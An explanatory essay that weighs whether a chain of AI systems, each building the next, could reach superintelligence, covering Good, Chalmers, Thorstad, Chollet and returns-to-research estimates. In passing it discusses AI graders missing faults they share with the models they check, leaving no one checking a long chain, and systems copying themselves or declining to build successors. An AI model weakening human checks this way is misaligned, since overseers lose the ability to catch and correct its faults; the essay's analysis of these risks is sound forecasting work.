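# Whether a Chain of AI Systems, Each Building the Next, Could Lead to Superintelligence

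## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. No system yet meets that definition. ASI might arrive through a chain of AI systems. People would build one that is good at AI research, that system would build or improve a successor, the successor would do the same with greater skill, and a later system in the chain would be superintelligent. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement (RSI). For decades it mostly interested mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Now AI companies openly pursue it and economists model it, because AI systems have begun to do a good part of the work of building AI systems.

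### Good's argument and what became of it

The usual starting point is a paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to the modern definition of ASI. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's leading models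 do, and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build it within the twentieth century. That date has passed, but the argument does not depend on it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists an earlier version of the idea by Good from 1959 and a 1951 text in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician Vernor Vinge stressed that smarter entities would create still smarter ones on ever shorter time scales, up to a point, the Singularity, beyond which human models of the future stop working. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky reframed the question in terms of returns on investment, asking how much new cognitive ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

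Good's paragraph begins with a machine that already outperforms every person at everything. Later writers start the chain much earlier, with systems that are merely useful in AI research and people still doing part of the work, so the term RSI now covers more cases. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses it whether humans do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and he includes chains whose gains soon stop. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses RSI more strictly to mean that an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which no system could then do. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's early definition required the system's capacity to improve to grow, and better performance at ordinary tasks was not enough.

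In the wide sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more, with much, little or no human involvement. This sense is the most useful for forecasting because it leaves open whether anything dramatic follows. It also isn't limited to a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can include AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure.

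### Three claims that people run together

Under the one name, people assert things of very different strength:

- AI helps to make better AI.
- This help makes progress accelerate by itself.
- The acceleration ends in superintelligence.

Good went from the first item on this list to the last in a single sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers later split the argument into explicit premises. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues observe that writers still conflate these ideas, and they give a testable definition of "accelerate by itself". Progress shows self-sustaining acceleration if its growth rate rises as the technology improves, while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

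AI can help a great deal without that happening. Suppose each new AI system doubles the research work that a laboratory gets through in a month, but each further improvement takes three times as much work as the one before, because the easy ideas are gone. If the first improvement took 12 months, the next takes 18 and the one after that 27. Progress slows down even though AI contributes at every step. If each improvement instead takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the steps take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and progress accelerates with no extra staff or chips. Yudkowsky called the outcome of this loop a "fizzle" if each unit of reinvested gain produces less than one new unit, "combustion" if it produces slightly more, and an explosion if it produces much more.

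So a forecaster can infer little from the mere existence of a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. They argue that AI could differ in the share of the work that the technology takes over. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively judge that AI's own loop is real and getting stronger, but still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, warn that an improvement procedure that never changes may produce a run of better and better AI agents. Such agents get better at their tasks, but not necessarily at an increasing rate.

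An acceleration can also stop short of superintelligence, either because it reaches a limit or because it stays narrow. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level routines that run a model already work at 50% efficiency, further effort can at most double that efficiency, and fast progress of that kind ends as a "growth spurt". Progress may stay narrow because AI research can be checked quickly and cheaply, since an agent can change some code, run it and see whether it got faster, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slow and costly experiments. AI could then improve rapidly at designing algorithms but lag in much else, and such a system would not be ASI.

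Another difficulty is that many mathematical models of the explosion describe growth in the quantity of AI labour, which Ord says would more precisely be called a "labour explosion". Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher. His own model therefore requires AI both to become cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do and to learn to do new kinds.

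Superintelligence also does not, in principle, depend on self-sustaining acceleration. Companies could reach it through steady progress by adding more chips and researchers. Evidence against an acceleration therefore bears mainly on when ASI might come and how abruptly, and does not show that ASI is out of reach.

### How developers make a frontier model

How far AI can drive the chain depends on what work goes into building each system. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

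Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a huge amount of text and other data, and the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. People choose and clean the data, design the network, write the code and keep tens of thousands of chips running. AI can take over much of the coding and monitoring, and it can write synthetic data to supplement data from the internet. But the training run itself still takes time. Chan and colleagues put current runs at up to three months or more, though more efficient methods could shorten them.

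Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns this model into a useful assistant and, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, is an increasingly important source of new capability. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. Developers may then ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores to guide the first model's training. In reinforcement learning more generally, the model attempts a problem many times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Checking takes almost no effort when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has a test suite.

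Humans once supplied nearly everything in post-training, but AI can now replace them at several points. Liu and colleagues describe methods in which a model writes its own worked solutions and trains on the ones that pass a filter, one copy of a model invents problems for another copy to solve, or AI judges replace human raters. They say the main hazard is that noise or bias in automated feedback can divert training from its goal and accumulate from round to round.

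Most of the computing power goes to experiments rather than to either kind of training. Researchers use experiments to test ideas, often on smaller models, before committing to an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments took the other 90%. Somebody has to decide which questions are worth that compute, design the experiments, run them and interpret the results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. If those gaps persist, people will remain involved in choosing the direction of research, even if they do little of the other work.

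Developers evaluate a new model to find out whether it is better and whether it is safe to use. They run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. AI can write test questions, grade answers and review code. Companies have a practical reason to let it, since Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. But handing over evaluation differs from handing over coding, because a grader that shares the faults of the model it grades will tend to miss them, and in a long chain there may be no one else checking.

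Finally, the developer runs the finished model, which is called inference. The size of a company's AI workforce depends on how many chips it owns and how much computing power each copy of the model uses. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level in AI research and used about as much computing power per copy as it does today, a single frontier developer's present chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way of organising its work. An AI agent can improve a harness without retraining the model.

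The chain closes at this last stage, because the running copies can write code, make data, and run experiments and tests for the next model. They can also help design better chips, but those gains take years to reach new models because they depend on factories and construction. Most of the debate therefore concerns software.

### Measures of progress

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. Tadepalli's examples of past gains include removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it trains on. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

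Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times as many chips and three times the efficiency has twelve times the effective compute. In models of a software-driven explosion, the stock of chips stops growing, so all further growth in effective compute has to come from better algorithms. Tadepalli uses the term more narrowly, for the amount of research labour that a stock of chips supplies when it runs AI researchers. His model leaves out the compute needed for training and for experiments, either of which might run short first.

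Capability has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so that one can compare models that never took the same tests. Differences between scores are meaningful, but a score twice as high does not mean a model is twice as capable. Cunningham and colleagues use the index in their calculations but acknowledge that it has flaws.

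### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

In its looser sense, an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI doing AI research. Chan and colleagues describe this as years of advances compressed into months or less. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers covered a scenario of this kind, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years because AI does most research and development. According to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely.

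Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the term for capability that goes to infinity in a finite time. The accelerating laboratory described earlier shows how a model can produce this. Its steps last 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, each three quarters as long as the last, so in theory infinitely many improvements fit into 48 months. Ord calls this singular growth. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, and he shows that progress can outpace every exponential curve without being singular. If no step in the laboratory example could take less than a month, capability would no longer reach infinity in a finite time, but the laboratory's research capacity would still end up doubling every month.

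Confusing the two senses leads to bad arguments on both sides. A proof that nothing physical can reach infinity does not rule out an explosion in the looser sense, and a model whose curve rises to infinity is not evidence that real growth would follow that curve for long. The two senses are easy to confuse in some models, such as Tadepalli's, where the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration and for singular growth are identical.

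### The questions a forecaster has to answer

1. Does the argument hold that each system could build a better one, and what does it assume?
2. Do the gains grow or shrink from one step to the next?
3. How fast can each step go, given the time that training runs, experiments and chip factories take?
4. Would capability jump suddenly or rise continuously, if quickly?
5. Could one capable system bring others into play, by finding them, copying itself or creating new ones?
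6. How much does AI speed up AI research at present?
7. What stages lie between AI that automates coding and AI that is superintelligent?
8. When might each of those stages come, and how much confidence does any date deserve?

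## Checking the argument that each system could build a better one

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's argument into premises that a critic can accept or reject one at a time. He distinguishes three levels. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

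1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops a system from using an ability it has, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build a successor.

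### The three premises

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, and only planets where it evolved have anyone to make the argument.

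Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods can't be extended to build a more intelligent system. For example, making a brain emulation more faithful doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning can be extended, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers expected a learning or evolutionary method to work, and developers did use learning, which supports the premise.

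In the third premise, Chalmers assumes that each system in the chain can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ (delta), the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ system (AI₁) and its maker (AI₀). If each system does so, a long enough chain leads to superintelligence. Chalmers notes that repeatedly adding a fixed amount might still fall short of the human-to-mouse gap, so he suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The chain then has to hold only until it reaches that multiple, which takes 49 steps if each system is 10% better than the last.

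The argument depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If it holds, a designer that is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can design systems that are 10% more intelligent than those its predecessor could design.

### Why "better" is not enough

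Without that thesis, "each system can build a better one" is compatible with almost any outcome. Chalmers mentions a chain in which the gains halve at each step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every system in that chain is better than its maker, but however long the chain runs, it never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level. The table compares it with a chain whose gains stay at 10% and two whose gains shrink more slowly. All four start at a level of 1 and gain 10% in the first step.

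| Size of each later gain | Level after 20 steps | Level after 50 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 6.7 | 117 | None |
| 99% of the one before | 5.7 | 45 | About 17,300 |
| 90% of the one before | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.65 |
| Half of the one before | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

An observer who saw only the first two or three systems would struggle to tell the top three rows apart, because their second gains are 10%, 9.9% and 9%. The first chain grows without limit, the second levels off at a point that would count as superintelligence by anybody's definition, and the third never triples its starting level. The second row also shows that a chain with a ceiling can still pass 100 times its starting level, in this case after 65 steps.

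The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that shrinking gains would reach a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his definitions exclude this, because each gap must be at least δ. That is correct and makes the argument valid, but a critic can instead deny that the next system in the chain will exist. Chalmers accepted this. He said that the prospects of an intelligence explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators on his article had focused on it.

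### The obstacles Chalmers allows for

Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups. One group, structural obstacles, would break the chain itself. Humans might already be near the highest possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one system to the next. Chalmers considers shrinking gains the most serious of these obstacles. He responds that Alan Turing was only modestly more capable than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. He adds that designers don't have to rely on small changes, because they can identify a promising kind of system that is quite different from current ones and build it directly.

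Chalmers shows that the argument needs only an ability that helps to create more of the same ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others, such as scientific reasoning. It doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. But the link could be weak. The argument then faces a correlation obstacle, because the self-improving ability could grow without much improving the abilities people care about. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* endorses the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI moves in a line from narrow competence through human level to superintelligence. Schneider describes "savant" systems that are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. A chain of AI systems, each better at programming than the last, might produce savants rather than superintelligence. Chalmers answers that a superb designer could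 set out to build systems with the missing abilities, even if it lacked them itself.

The remaining group, manifestation obstacles, covers Chalmers's defeaters. He thinks the most likely ones are motivational, meaning that people might choose not to build such systems, or the systems might choose not to build successors.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most thorough philosophical attack on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he denies that growth would keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence because fast growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model implied that the human population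 would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to stabilize at around 11 billion by 2100.

His objection to Chalmers's Turing example is hard to answer. The example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that large returns last through a long series of improvements. It also substitutes design ability for intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that intelligence brings design ability.

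Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty US drug approvals in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves. Even a slight decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

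His semiconductor figures also support the best reply. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. Progress continued because research effort grew faster than the problems got harder. An AI chain could do the same if each improvement yielded enough additional research labour. That happened in the accelerating laboratory described earlier, where each step took one and a half times as much work as the last but the amount of work done per month doubled. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the chip industry could draw extra money and people from the rest of a growing economy, whereas a self-sustaining loop has to produce its own extra effort. Whether research effort or difficulty grows faster has to be measured, and economists have tried to estimate it.

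Even then, extra copies of an AI researcher may not be worth as much as extra people. *Rebooting the singularity* is a post announcing a defence of the hypothesis, co-written by the post's author and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. A reader objected along these lines, and the author replied with an imaginary machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. Copies of Ava could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that hired ordinary engineers would soon have to settle for less able people. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would all have the same blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the first thousand copies would add more than the next thousand. Developers could reduce the problem by training varied AI researchers, but a million copies may still do less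 than a million times the work of one.

Thorstad's next concern is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and one tenth cannot change, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations are obvious candidates for the slow tenth. The arithmetic is sound, but it limits the speed-up without stopping progress, and ten times the present pace would still be extraordinary. Researchers may also find methods that rely less on the slow part. And if a bottleneck lengthens each step without reducing the gain from it, it affects when the chain reaches superintelligence more than whether it does (Ord treats the length of a step as the loop's generation time). Physical limits also mean that any chain must end somewhere. Transistors, for example, are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they cannot shrink much further. But Chalmers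 sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to the limits that physics imposes, and the argument requires only that those limits leave enough room for superintelligence.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which hardly anyone believes.

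This objection depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither scale is the true one, and neither measures how much better a system has become at designing AI. Chalmers's argument also depends on the scale, and he admits that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on a suitably compressed one. Thorstad is right that doubling the chips does not double a system's intelligence, but he has not shown that its usefulness in AI research grows too slowly to keep a chain going.

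*Rebooting the singularity* also argues that a weaker version of the hypothesis has much better support than the strong one Thorstad attacks, and is nearly as worrying for safety. The distinction matters because ASI does not require any particular growth curve. Thorstad weakens the claim that proportionate gains would continue through dozens of steps, for which Chalmers offers little evidence. But most of Thorstad's objections do not rule out a shorter chain with larger steps, or one whose gains shrink slowly.

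### Chollet's case that intelligence needs a world around it

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to the idea of a mind that grows by working on itself. He argued that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an environment, a culture and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not acquire language or ordinary human abilities. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the factory to produce more. As evidence, he observed in a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2018) that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Civilisation may do so, with its books, computers and accumulated science, but he thought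 an AI it produced would be no more able than a person to design a greater intelligence alone.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) answers the essay passage by passage. He agrees that a mind needs experience of its surroundings, but says this doesn't show how much it needs or how long getting it takes. His main example is Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no human could have rediscovered it alone and then beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. He also argues that because all humans have nearly the same brain, the modest worldly power of very clever people reveals little about what a differently designed mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is a poor guide to whether humans can reach the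 Moon.

AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can surpass what a civilisation has built up. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and a program can play millions of games at almost no cost. Large training experiments are slow and expensive. The better reply on culture is that AI systems can have one too, and no one now proposes building the solitary brain in Chollet's comparison. Chalmers had already pointed out that if intelligence requires a body, surroundings and other intelligent systems, designers can build them in. Today's models are trained on much of civilisation's written record, and a developer runs a great many copies that can use computers, read papers and build on one another's results.

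Chollet's point about bottlenecks has held up better. In an interview excerpt titled *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He regards science as the closest existing analogue and argues that it has advanced at a roughly constant rate even though its tools keep improving. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this about recent science but blames human institutions, and he counters that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. Economic growth shows that people often get around obstacles, but steady exponential growth falls short of an explosion. Yudkowsky himself guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might become only 50 times faster. Both men therefore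 expect bottlenecks to absorb much of the benefit, though they disagree about how much would be left.

Chollet has since founded Ndea, a laboratory that, according to The Decoder, aims to build AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science. This is consistent with his essay, which argues against an intelligence explosion but doesn't dispute that AI can improve itself.

### "Sixty years without empirical validation"

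Some critics argue from the historical record rather than address the argument's premises. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi writes that the intelligence explosion has gone sixty years without empirical validation, with "exactly zero instances" since Good wrote about it. Several of his factual claims were reasonable when he made them, but some have become outdated in the year since.

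His central claim that no system has shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement still stands. In September 2026, the leading laboratories were describing autonomous improvement as near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), so they had not achieved it. His statement that people made the major advances in model design between 2023 and 2025 concerns a finished period, so nothing in 2026 could overturn it. That statement also fits Anthropic's report in June that Claude was still much weaker at choosing research goals than at carrying out experiments.

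The evidence no longer supports his claim that humans control the relevant choices "at every stage", a phrase he takes from a review by McKenzie and colleagues that is missing from his reference list. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), an otherwise sceptical article, reports that by May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. Models also write training data and grade one another's answers. People still set the direction, but they no longer do or check all of the work.

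Recent evidence also counts against El Louadi's claim that progress shows no acceleration and depends entirely on resources that humans supply. Salvaggio reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI assistance caused most of the speed-up. METR attaches substantial uncertainty to this estimate, and the acceleration it describes is far smaller than an explosion.

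Two of his graphs were weak evidence even in 2025. One shows a smooth line of progress from 2012 to 2025 with no bend, but it plots predicted performance rather than measured results. He calculated the predictions from the growth in computing power using a scaling law, a formula relating the two, so the line cannot show whether AI has begun to improve itself. The other graph compares rising research spending with shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, however quickly the models were improving.

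Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence against Good's claim than they seem. He claimed that an explosion would follow if a machine surpassed people at designing machines. For nearly all of that time no machine could do any useful AI research, so the condition was never met and the claim was never tested. A sceptic can fairly cite small self-improvement experiments that levelled off after one or two rounds. El Louadi himself concedes that data up to 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration.

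### How this judgement goes wrong

One mistake is to treat a possible chain as a proven one. Chalmers recounts a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, who defined a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects the explosion, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but showing this requires measuring the gains over several steps. Two or three impressive models in a row are too few to distinguish between the rows of the table.

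A chain of AI systems can slow down without stopping. Falling research productivity, a new bottleneck or a disappointing model shows that gains have become smaller or harder to achieve, but not where they will end. A forecaster who sees that each gain is slightly smaller than the last should ask how fast the gains are shrinking and how far the chain still has to go. For example, if every step brought a 10% gain, a hundredfold improvement would take 49 steps. If the gains started at 10% and each was 1% smaller than the one before, it would take 65 steps. If each was 10% smaller, the chain would never reach a hundredfold improvement.

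## Estimating whether gains grow or shrink at each step

Thorstad's drug and semiconductor figures show research getting harder, and the accelerating laboratory shows how a growing AI workforce could more than offset that difficulty. Economists determine which effect is stronger using an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Applied to AI research, the equation reduces the question to a comparison between two numbers.

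### Jones's equation

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour. δ is a constant that sets the units and has nothing to do with Chalmers's δ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportional gain per year:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. When several teams chase the same idea, the later ones add little. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.4, twice as many are only 32% faster, and a thousand times as many are only 16 times faster.

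β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year for ever. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate that the team can achieve by 29%. A field with a positive β and a constant number of researchers therefore slows down, and it needs an ever larger workforce to keep up its pace.

### Letting AI do the research

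Now suppose that AI does all the research. The labour supply is then the computing power that runs AI researchers, C, multiplied by the research work that each unit of it yields. If that yield rises in step with algorithmic efficiency, L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, only the last term can change. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates with no extra chips or people. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

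In the table, the first doubling of A takes 6 months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| λ − β | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 21 months | 121 months | 605 months |

In the top row, A reaches infinity after about 46 months. But the rows separate slowly. The first three doublings take 16 months in the top row and 21 in the bottom one, and noisy data could easily hide that difference.

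The accelerating laboratory fits the same equation. Its research labour doubled at each step, and each step took one and a half times as much work as the last, which corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 0.58.

Forecasters often summarise λ and β in a single number called r, but not all of them define it the same way. Ord's r is 1+λ−β, the exponent in the AI version of the equation. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use r for λ/β. Both have a threshold of 1, which makes them easy to confuse. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.5. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, Ord's is still 1.2 but theirs is 3. Most researchers estimate the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research.

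### How researchers estimate the returns

The usual method estimates λ and β from the history of human research and assumes that they would also apply to AI researchers. If efficiency and labour have both grown at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, so λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. If efficiency grew at 40% a year while labour grew at 20%, the returns, λ/β, would be 2.

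This method gives the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends on λ. In the American productivity data that economists often use, labour and technology rise so closely together that 67 years of observations contain only about three years' worth of information for telling λ and β apart. Modellers therefore often rely on an assumption. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, starts from a ratio of 1.25 and a λ of 0.4, which makes β 0.32. With those values, if the first doubling takes 6 months, ten doublings take 47 months. With the same ratio but a λ of 1, they would take 35 months.

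λ is also the number most likely to differ between people and AI. Past research workforces grew over years, whereas a company could multiply its AI workforce many times over in a short period, far outside the range of the data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the practice of inferring an explosion from past growth rates, because research can only be split among so many workers at once.

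### The estimates so far

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made the first careful estimates for software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured efficiency by converting each gain in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the computing power it saved, which gave 255 data points. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. They estimated a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so the returns were 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With those returns, a program's progress would slow down if it had to supply its own research labour, but a value slightly above 1 is also consistent with the data.

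The chess data also show a weakness in the simple method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives returns of 2.4, about three times the result of the full statistical model. The simple method works only when growth is steady, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing papers, which they combined with deliberately vague starting assumptions. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

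| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1. The same researchers found returns of about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, which suggests that the measure of research effort was poor.

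Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises this work, gives the chess result the most weight because it has the best data. It also notes a mismatch in the other fields. The AI version of Jones's equation requires the cost of running an AI researcher to fall, but the vision figures measure the computing power needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a model needs in training. Either could improve without making a finished model cheaper to run.

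Eth and Davidson built on these results in 2025. They started from the computer vision estimate and a rougher calculation for algorithms in general. Algorithmic efficiency rose by 28% a year while the computing workforce grew by about 7%, which implies returns of 4. They argued that such figures miss improvements in post-training and new abilities, each of which might double the returns, and settled on a best guess of 1 to 4. Because the data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, they cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that has to run on fixed hardware. Their adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and each is large enough to change whether gains are expected to grow or shrink at each step.

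They also showed what a fizzle might look like. If λ is 1, returns are 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. With returns of 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Physical limits would eventually end either pattern.

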